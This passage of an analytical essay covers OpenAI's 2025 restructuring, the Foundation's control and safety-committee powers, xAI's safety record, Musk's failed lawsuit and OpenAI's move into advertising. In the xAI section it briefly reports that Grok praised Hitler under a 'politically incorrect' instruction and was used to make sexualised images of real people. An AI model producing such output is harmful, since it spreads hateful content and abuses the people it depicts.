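Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Bonta. Bonta said in October 2025 that his own investigation had lasted a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office's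 *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

The mission statement in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation constrained OpenAI more than anything else it had said about its mission, because charity law made it enforceable. The founders filed the certificate in 2015, when they had no product and little reason to expect a fight over it. Ten years later, it gave two elected attorneys general grounds to intervene. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and Jennings's office took OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Without the attorneys general, OpenAI would very probably have ended the nonprofit's control, since it had published a plan to do so and explained why.

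Keeping the nonprofit in control seems to have hurt OpenAI less than its December arguments implied. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reports Altman as saying that the Japanese investor SoftBank reaffirmed a commitment of up to $30 billion after the reversal. That suggests investors cared more about getting ordinary shares than about getting rid of the nonprofit. But SoftBank is only one investor, and it may have expected the nonprofit's control to mean little in practice.

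OpenAI still removed the caps on investors' profits. Altman wrote that they had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. This reasoning is odd because competition lowers profits, so OpenAI would be less likely to reach the caps in a crowded market, and keeping them would cost investors less. Investors who wanted the caps removed presumably thought OpenAI might reach them. Altman also argued that the old arrangement was complicated, which is more convincing because OpenAI had agreed to different caps with different investors and had to explain them to every new one.

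Some opponents still objected to the revised plan. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked both officials to reject it, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal powers.

### Who owns and controls OpenAI

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, according to OpenAI. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

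Microsoft also renegotiated its contract. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware and its exclusive right to supply cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares called Class N. In a memorandum signed on 27 October, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and OpenAI agreed that the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds these shares, and that it can remove directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with exceptions for some acquisitions, create new shares with the right to vote on directors. The Foundation's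 board can give up the Class N shares.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, then at the stakes held at closing they could remove a director whom the Foundation supported only if Microsoft agreed. The Foundation's 26 per cent is too small to block the vote, but without Microsoft the other shareholders have only 47 per cent. The Foundation could appoint a similar replacement the next day, so this power is more useful for putting pressure on directors than for taking over the company.

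### The rules on safety and security

For most decisions, the directors of OpenAI Group balance the mission against other interests, as any PBC's directors do. On safety and security, however, the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, and forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In September 2025, Bret Taylor, the board's chair, had made a weaker promise in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), that the mission would always guide safety decisions.

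The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even if the model passes the risk thresholds that OpenAI itself writes. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get, plus anything else they receive about safety. This access is a sensible fix, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had relied on him and a few executives to tell them how OpenAI tested its models.

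The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety and security decisions. Stopping a dangerous model clearly counts, but denying a safety team the computing power it was promised, as OpenAI reportedly did to the Superalignment team, might be treated as an ordinary budget decision. Not For Private Gain faulted the rule for not explicitly covering other matters where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying. It also noted that the committee's powers are partly defined in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not made public.

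The new rule is narrower than the 2019 structure, which put the duty to the mission first in every decision, but it is far stronger than anything in the December plan. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on that plan and "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", and both judgments seem right.

### The other concessions

The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever research, models, technology and staff time the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its own board decides which directors count as independent.

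Senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must give the office at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The Foundation pays for any experts the office hires to review such a change. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so one who objected would still have to go to court. Bonta's office showed it was willing to do that when California sued OpenAI over its safeguards in November 2026.

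One of OpenAI's concessions, a promise to keep its headquarters in California, had little to do with AGI. The memorandum containing it begins with several paragraphs about jobs, economic growth and tax revenue. Attorneys general are elected politicians with their own reasons to want a large employer to stay. The promise may also help the mission a little by keeping OpenAI close to one of the two officials who can enforce it.

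OpenAI also agreed that the company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it would use to carry out the mission. An attorney in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions". Publishing the Charter revived the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. But OpenAI did not write that promise into the company's certificate, which, according to Not For Private Gain, was necessary to make it legally binding. The new principles OpenAI published six months later did not include the promise.

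### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

Before October 2025, the nonprofit was entitled to everything OpenAI earned above the caps on investors' and employees' returns. It now owns 26 per cent of the company. Let *V* be the total value OpenAI creates for its owners, and *C* the most that all the capped investors and employees could receive together. Leaving out the small capped stake the nonprofit also held, it would have received the larger of zero and *V* − *C* under the old arrangement, compared with 0.26*V* under the new one.

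OpenAI has not disclosed the current caps, so the $300 billion used for *C* below is invented. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Total value (*V*) | Nonprofit's share above the caps | 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 52 |
| 405 | 105 | 105 |
| 500 | 200 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,700 | 1,300 |

The nonprofit gets the same amount either way when *V* − 300 = 0.26*V*, which makes *V* about $405 billion. Below that, the stake is worth more to the nonprofit. Above it, the caps would have paid more, by a margin that grows with *V*. For any *C*, the break-even point is about 1.35 times *C*, so if the caps added up to $1 trillion, the stake would be the better deal until OpenAI had created about $1.35 trillion.

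The October valuation of about $500 billion made the Foundation's stake worth $130 billion. That isn't enough to tell which arrangement was better, because the valuation is a market price on one day, while the caps applied to what investors would receive over the company's whole life. The Foundation's percentage will also shrink if OpenAI issues more shares, although each new investor would have added to *C* under the old system.

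The old arrangement looks better when the outcome is uncertain. If OpenAI is equally likely to end up creating $100 billion or $2 trillion, and *C* is still $300 billion, the caps would give the nonprofit either nothing or $1.7 trillion, an average of $850 billion. The stake would give it $26 billion or $520 billion, an average of $273 billion. OpenAI had introduced the caps because it thought AGI might create far more wealth than it needed to pay investors, and the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on that wealth.

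In return, the nonprofit got money sooner and with less risk. Under the caps, it might have waited decades for its share, and AGI could have arrived first. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to technical work on reducing AI's risks. He gave no timetable. Not For Private Gain welcomed the commitment to reducing AI's risks, but worried that the Foundation might avoid paying for research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's models.

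The attorneys general seem to have helped the nonprofit bargain for a larger stake. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a proposed stake of about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain put at between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation. In February Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. By September OpenAI was promising the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. Part of that increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose.

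The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17 per cent a year. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" in that case but had not said how much when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal that November. The group pointed out that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer fast growth when the public might be better off with caution. Its ordinary shares do the same. This conflict already existed under the caps, which gave the nonprofit an even stronger financial interest in enormous profits. But the Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with the share price, which a decision by its own safety committee could lower.

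### Changes to the mission's wording

OpenAI's early tax filings described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its December 2024 post, OpenAI said it "rephrased" the mission when it created the capped-profit company in 2019, and that the new wording served the same goal. But the Charter had already used that wording, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, a year earlier. By then the founders had spent months discussing how to bring in investors, and the phrase about financial return would have been hard to keep.

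OpenAI later removed explicit references to safety from its mission. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the company published in October 2026, says that OpenAI "quietly dropped" them during the restructuring. It relies on a *Fortune* article from February 2026. The OpenAI Foundation now gives its mission as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

People who worry about OpenAI's priorities can reasonably dislike the new summary of its mission, but the edit did not free the company from any duty. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation already stated its purpose in nearly the same words, and the memorandum with California keeps the certificate's version as the mission. Both documents carry much more legal weight than a summary on a tax form or a website. In the same restructuring, OpenAI accepted a binding rule that its directors put the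 mission ahead of profit on safety and security.

In December 2024, OpenAI made a less noticed change that mattered more, writing that it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective" and not only as building one particular system. Its earlier agreements had treated AGI as a single event, after which Microsoft's licence would stop and the nonprofit would decide what to do with the technology. If the mission is continuous, that event never happens. Under the October 2025 terms, the Foundation had no special right to govern AGI beyond its powers over directors and safety, and Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI.

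### The first year of the new structure

OpenAI promised that within a year the Foundation would have a second director, in addition to safety committee chair Zico Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two finance executives, David Vélez of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY, but it said both would also join the company's board. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who it said would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

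That appointment made two separate directors out of eleven. In describing the promise, OpenAI had said an existing director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, and the California memorandum refers to a "current" director, but nobody left the company's board to fulfill the promise. Delaware's version requires only that there be two separate directors. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

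The other nine directors sit on both boards. If the company's board makes a bad decision, the people who can remove its members are mostly those same members. The memorandum addresses this with annual training in the duties directors owe to each organisation, which is unlikely to change how they vote on their own performance. OpenAI says it overlapped the boards because separate ones would produce "fragmented governance". That can happen, as it did at Ben & Jerry's, but some disagreement between the boards is the point of having a nonprofit parent.

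Some directors also have interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. The *Report Card* lists OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo hold equity, and notes that OpenAI is a partner of Sierra, the company Taylor runs. OpenAI counts Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors. These ties make it harder to rely on the board's own judgment of who is independent, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

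Christiano is much harder to dismiss as an insider's choice. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined the safety committee because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially if it "rises to the occasion".

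*Not For Private Gain* argued in 2025 that part-time directors could not oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the committee had full-time staff and outside experts. The *Report Card* says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such requirement.

*OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on Christiano's appointment, states that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI had released the week before. The release shows that the committee did not stop Astra, but not whether it delayed the model or demanded changes, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can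 apply that standard to the models OpenAI releases, but they can apply it to the committee only if OpenAI discloses the committee's decisions.

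## Musk's rival company and his suit against OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk, a former donor to OpenAI, fought it in court for more than two years, claiming that its leaders had stolen a charity. He also controlled a competitor, xAI, and could have given it any mission, legal form and safeguards he liked. His choices there are some of the best evidence of how much OpenAI's mission mattered to him.

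### xAI's mission and record

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 9 March, about two weeks before the letter came out, he had incorporated an AI company in Nevada. He did not strictly contradict himself, because a new company with no model could hardly have broken the pause. But the pause would have held back every company he needed to catch without hindering him. Musk had called AI an existential threat years earlier, so he may well have meant what he signed, but his signature is not much evidence of it.

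When Musk introduced xAI that July, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He presented this as a plan for safety, arguing that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out because people are an interesting part of it. The argument has a large gap, since people can harm what interests them, as biologists do when they experiment on mice. It also assumes that a company can give a model one overriding motive and be sure the motive will last, which nobody yet knows how to do.

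xAI's stated commitment to truth affected its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 Grok had a standing instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. That month Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised and removed the instruction. A company that only wanted to sell a chatbot to businesses would probably not have included that instruction. But Musk also wanted a product that stood out from ChatGPT, so the commitment to truth may have served partly to justify a marketing choice.

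xAI was slow to adopt the safety practices that its competitors had already made routine. It released its Grok 4 model in the same week as the Hitler posts and published no safety report on it until August. It also missed its own deadline for a finished policy on catastrophic risks by about three months. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated xAI because people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and the company then restricted the feature. None of these failures was close to the catastrophe Musk had warned about. They were much easier to prevent, though, and a company founded on fear of AI would be expected to do better than average at preventing them.

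Musk had set xAI up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, without announcing it. By that May, Musk had already sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of humanity, and he sued again three months later. Giving up the status probably changed little inside xAI, because outsiders could not have enforced the directors' duties and Musk controlled the company anyway. But he dropped it even though, for the same reasons, keeping it would probably have been little burden.

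### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI had bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that SpaceX paid entirely in stock, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk controlled both companies, so nobody independent of him had to agree on the price.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing its shares, gives the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding "the true nature of the universe", and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". SpaceX describes Grok as a "truth-seeking" model and says that AI "accelerates" the mission. Fortune (2026) read the mission statement as showing that the company's mismatched parts have a single purpose.

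The accounts suggest the merger had a simpler purpose, to help pay for AI with revenue from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, while Starlink brought in nearly 70 per cent of the company's revenue. In 2018 Musk had similarly wanted Tesla's car sales to pay for OpenAI's research. The mission statement is broad enough to cover rockets, satellites, a social network and a chatbot, so it would have justified almost any merger among Musk's companies. SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic, one of Grok's main competitors, for $1.25 billion a month, as Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025.

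Musk's control of SpaceX is nearly complete. The company expected him to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the offering, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Holders of those shares elect a majority of the board, and Musk's other votes let him choose the rest. Time (2026) reports that he co-founded OpenAI out of concern that Google would develop powerful AI and other billionaires would control it. In 2017 he told his co-founders that his control of a for-profit OpenAI would be temporary. He kept control at xAI and then SpaceX, where he was free to set the terms. His conduct is consistent with a fear of the wrong person controlling AGI, but not with Sutskever and Brockman's insistence that no single person should control it.

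Musk's pay is tied to a goal for civilisation, the settlement of Mars. In January 2026 SpaceX awarded him a billion restricted shares in 15 nearly equal parts, each with its own target for the company's market value, up to $7.5 trillion. He receives none of them until Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. Fortune (2026) reports that the shares could be worth $600 billion or more and that his salary in 2025 was $54,080. It adds that he would get more stock if SpaceX puts giant data centres in space.

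A pay contract with a numerical target is far more specific than a mission statement, and chief executives rarely accept a condition they may not live to meet. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, worries that Starlink's profits "may be squandered on sending people to Mars" instead of going to shareholders. To an investor, a mission that constrains a company would look like this. But the mission constrains Musk himself only loosely, because he keeps his enormous existing stake whether or not anyone reaches Mars. The rewards connected with AI are for building more computing capacity, and none of the reported conditions depends on whether the AI is safe.

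### The claims against OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He withdrew the case on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. OpenAI (2025) counted 26 claims by Musk and xAI, which had joined as a plaintiff, in its October 2025 motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed half of them by then, including breach of an express contract, false advertising and racketeering.

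Musk kept narrowing his case before the trial. In October 2025 he dropped the claim that he and OpenAI had an implied contract, although an alleged "founding agreement" had been at the centre of his original complaint. He also gave up his fraud claims. Fortune (2026) reports that this left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited unfairly from what he gave. A third claim accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

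Musk had also asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring until the trial, and she refused in March 2025. At a hearing in February, she called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, according to Fortune (2025). His lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in her order she described the founders' emails as "highly suggestive" but the existence of a charitable trust as "a toss-up". She also noted evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company himself.

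But she wrote that the balance "would certainly tip" towards Musk if the donations had created a trust (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and she offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue. He had given the money through donor-advised funds and Y Combinator's charitable arm, which passed it on to OpenAI. A donor-advised fund takes legal ownership of a gift, and the donor can then only advise the fund on where the money should go. OpenAI said Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it.

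Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She said at a hearing that there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, and then let the case go to a jury, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026).

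### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, while his request to block the restructuring was pending, Musk and a group of investors that included xAI offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI's board preserved the charity's mission and stopped the conversion. The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. In April OpenAI countersued, calling the bid a sham meant to disrupt its business.

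The bid is hard to reconcile with the lawsuit. Musk was telling a court that OpenAI's technology belonged to a charity and must not enrich private investors, while offering to buy it with a group of private investors. His offer to withdraw the bid answers part of this objection, and so does the price, since a charity that sells an asset for what it is worth still has the money to pursue its purpose. However, the buyers would have gained control of a leading AGI developer, and the public would have had only Musk's word about what they would do with it.

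Whatever its motive, the bid probably helped the nonprofit. OpenAI's directors had to show that the charity would get fair value in the restructuring, and Musk offered more than three times the $30 billion stake reported in January. The figures aren't directly comparable, because his bid was for control and the $30 billion was for a minority stake. But the charity was about to give up control without extra compensation, and his offer publicly put a price on that control.

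### What each side argued at the trial

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's case depended on whether he had given OpenAI his $38 million for a specific purpose, because a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a charitable trust that a donor can enforce. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) reports that the judge gave the jury the example of a hospital. A gift to support its research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a gift to the hospital itself generally doesn't.

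Musk said he had given the money to develop AI safely, as open source, and for humanity's benefit rather than anyone's private gain. He said the breach came in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion and received valuable rights to OpenAI's technology. His lawyers argued that the company had moved its staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit, leaving the nonprofit a "shell". They also pointed to the insiders' stakes, worth about $30 billion for Brockman and $7 billion for Sutskever, and to OpenAI's contracts with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

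OpenAI answered that the money came without conditions and that nobody had promised that it would remain only a nonprofit forever. In 2017, Musk had supported creating a for-profit company if he controlled it. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports trial evidence that he agreed to the for-profit subsidiary and decided not to invest after losing his bid for control. OpenAI's lawyers also said that the nonprofit, whose stake had grown to about $200 billion, was better off than any donor could have hoped.

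OpenAI had the stronger argument about whether it had to stay a nonprofit. Musk's emails from 2015 and 2017 show him doubting the structure, and he had no document in which anyone agreed to keep it permanently. His argument about open source was stronger than his 2016 emails suggest. OpenAI acknowledged in its motion that its original certificate of incorporation said it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" and "when applicable" leave plenty of room, but OpenAI made this statement in a legal document rather than a blog post.

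OpenAI amended that clause in April 2020, undertaking to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit and removing the mention of open source. Two months later it began selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the model. The timing suggests that OpenAI changed the wording because it was about to become inconvenient, although it may have been updating its certificate to reflect a long-standing plan to become less open. Of OpenAI's changes to the wording of its mission, this one may have the clearest commercial use.

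The charity's $200 billion is a defence against the charge that insiders had looted it, but it does not show that OpenAI developed AI in the way Musk said he had paid for. A donor who pays for research on a disease can still complain if the hospital builds a car park instead, however profitable the car park is.

Both sides spent much of the trial attacking the other's motives. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit an attempt "to gin up something to harm a competitor" (quoted in Time), and a good deal of evidence supports him. xAI was a plaintiff in the case. It also accused OpenAI, in a separate suit, of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A different judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In a third suit, in Texas, xAI challenged Apple's deal to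 build ChatGPT into the iPhone. It settled with Apple in September but was still pursuing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Those last two suits did not concern a charity's mission, and any competitor might have brought them.

The remedies Musk sought are consistent with both accounts of his motive. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and none of it to him. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure, and supervise OpenAI's pursuit of its mission. Someone who cared only about the charity could have asked for all of this, but so could the owner of a competitor, because the same orders would have crippled OpenAI as it was preparing to list its shares. OpenAI called the remedies a "legal ambush" when Musk set them out shortly before the trial.

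### How the time limit decided the case

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she immediately adopted its finding and dismissed all the claims.

Each claim had its own time limit, which set a cut-off date counted back from the day Musk sued. A claim was too late if he knew or should have known before its cut-off date that he could bring it. Piedmont Exedra gives the dates.

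| Claim | Against | Date of suit | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk said he had no reason to sue until OpenAI's 2023 deal with Microsoft, which came after all three cut-off dates. His lawyer, Steven Molo, called that deal a "horse of a different color". Musk said Microsoft's earlier investments, in 2019 and 2021, had not troubled him.

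The defendants could point to several earlier events. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of the capped-profit company, and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI that July. In September 2020, the month OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, Musk wrote on Twitter that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly brought up that tweet. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the defendants added that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the time limit ran out.

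Musk's September 2020 tweet alone would have been enough to defeat the trust claim. If he knew then that Microsoft had captured the charity, he had three years to sue, until September 2023, so even his first suit, in February 2024, came five months too late. If the limitations period began with the draft announcement of March 2019, it expired in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. The jury's finding means it did not accept that the 2023 deal started a new limitations period.

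The defendants argued that they had done nothing wrong and that, if they had, Musk should have noticed years earlier. These arguments were a little awkward to make together but compatible, since a court can hold that any complaint about the 2019 structure came too late without deciding whether it had merit.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said, in posts quoted by WIRED, that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" as long as they hid it for long enough. He has this backwards. Concealment would have given him more time, because the time limit for suing starts only when the donor knows or should know about the breach. His problem was that OpenAI had publicly announced the capped-profit company and Microsoft's investment, and he had publicly complained about Microsoft.

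Savitt insisted that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", arguing that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. That overstates what the jurors decided, which was when Musk should have known about his claims, not why he waited. WIRED notes that several jurors had expressed unfavourable views of him before they were selected, which is a reason for some caution about the verdict. However, the judge, who had heard the same evidence, said that a "substantial amount" of it supported their finding.

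### What the court left undecided

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form. They did not decide whether:

- Musk's donations created a charitable trust;
- OpenAI breached it, through the 2023 Microsoft deal or in any other way;
- Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves;
- Microsoft knowingly helped them.

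The case also ended without anyone deciding whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, argue that this question is now "deferred indefinitely", at least legally. Even a win for Musk might not have settled it. The jury would have compared OpenAI's conduct with the purpose of one man's donations, which could have been narrower than the mission or different from it. For example, OpenAI could have broken a promise to Musk about open source and still done what was best for humanity, or made AGI more dangerous while keeping every promise to him.

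Musk said soon after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. The appeal that MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July is in xAI's separate trade-secret case. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that some of Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI were left for a possible second phase of the trial. In federal court a party can usually appeal only after the judge has dealt with every claim, so those claims may delay an appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult even without that delay. When Musk should have known about his claims is a question of fact, and appeals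 courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact.

### Donors as enforcers of a mission

In principle, a donor is a useful check on a charity. Attorneys general have many charities to watch and small budgets, while a donor knows what the founders said when they asked for the money and may be angry enough to pay for years of litigation. Musk had these advantages and was the richest person in the world, but he won nothing in court.

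Most donors have very few rights they can enforce against a charity. Law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit. A donor could put conditions in writing, or keep a right to take the money back if the charity changes its purpose. But keeping that control can cost the donor the immediate tax deduction, which depends on giving the money up, and few people will accept a higher tax bill for the right to sue a charity they currently admire.

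Even a careful donor can find it hard to know when to sue. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit still had full control, the company had no product, and the caps on returns were in place. A judge would probably have found a suit premature then, because it would have concerned harm that might never happen. By 2023 the harm was much easier to describe, but a jury could say that the warning signs had been there for years. Musk could have protected himself by suing over the GPT-3 licence, though he would have been asking a court to break up a research company that was still losing money.

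A donor who can afford such a case is likely to have other interests in the outcome. Musk's company xAI stood to gain if he won. According to WIRED, he tried to settle shortly before the trial, and the public would have had no say in the terms. Other donors had given OpenAI more than twice as much as Musk had, and they had no say in the suit either. An attorney general has political interests, as the promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California shows, but does not own a competing AI company.

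The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had a much easier legal task. They could rely on the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so they did not need to prove that anyone had made a restricted gift. They helped keep the nonprofit in control and obtained a binding rule on safety decisions without a trial, whereas Musk failed to win court supervision of the same mission.

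His suit was far more useful as a source of information. It made public the founders' emails, Brockman's diary and hours of sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal, most of which would otherwise have stayed private. The attorneys general published the terms they agreed with OpenAI, but much less of the evidence behind them. Gonzalez Rogers, who had questioned Musk's motives throughout, said after the verdict that the trial had been worth holding "to bring clarity". A donor's suit can produce this kind of disclosure whatever the donor's motives, and even if it fails.

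As a director of OpenAI, Musk was in a stronger position to sue than a donor. California law allows a charity's director to sue over a breach of its charitable trust, even if the director never gave it money or attached conditions to a gift. Musk resigned as a director in February 2018, a year before OpenAI created the company he later sued over.

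## Choosing customers, investors and sources of revenue, 2024 to 2026

Musk's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. A company's decisions about whose money to take can be better evidence than a trial, because they show how much money it will give up for its principles. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether to sell advertising. Anthropic also had to decide whether to take investment from Gulf monarchies, whether to sell to Chinese-owned companies and whether to accept the American military's terms.

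### Advertising in chatbots

In a talk at Harvard in May 2024, Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and described it as "a last resort" for OpenAI (Abiri, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, 2026). Twenty months later, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or the $8-a-month tier. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company wrote that its pursuit of advertising was "always in support of" its mission, because ads would let more people use AI without paying or with fewer limits. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not show ads near topics such as health or politics.

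OpenAI had called advertising a last resort, which meant it was prepared to use it eventually. Abiri, a law professor, therefore overstates the company's position in writing that it had spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI. But OpenAI did not claim in January that it had run out of other options, and it described its subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong".

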